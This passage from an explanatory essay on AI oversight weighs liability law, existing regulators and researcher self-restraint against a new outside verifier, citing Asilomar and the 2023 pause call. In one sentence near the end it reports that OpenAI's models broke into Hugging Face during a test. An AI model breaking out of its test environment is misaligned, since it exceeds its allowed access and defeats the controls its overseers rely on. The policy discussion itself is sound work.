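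Liability lawsuits come after the harm, and a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer before its victims were paid. A comment on the newsletter Hyperdimensional raises the opposite worry, that court decisions could badly damage AI development for little gain. Victims also need evidence, much of which belongs to the developer. An outside verifier's records could help them prove their case, so liability law may work better alongside such verifiers than as a substitute for them.

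The other alternative is to rely on existing regulators. The FDA has expertise in medicine and California's DMV has expertise in cars, and both can already keep dangerous products away from the public. A new AI agency would have to learn these fields or duplicate the regulators' work. For most everyday uses of AI, giving existing regulators more technical staff is probably the better choice.

Researchers could also restrain themselves, as biologists did in the 1970s. The biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and resumed under agreed restrictions. Vermeer attributes this success partly to their being a small community that agreed on the risks. Self-restraint was less successful in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies after work that other researchers had known about. AI developers agree less about the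 risks than the biologists did and compete harder, and in 2023 they ignored a public call for a pause.

These alternatives leave a gap before a model is built into a product, sold to a customer or used in an industry. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and no existing regulator clearly had the job of checking beforehand that the test was secure. A new outside body could help most at this stage, even if it at first checked only the security of the test environment and left the harder question of the model's safety for later.
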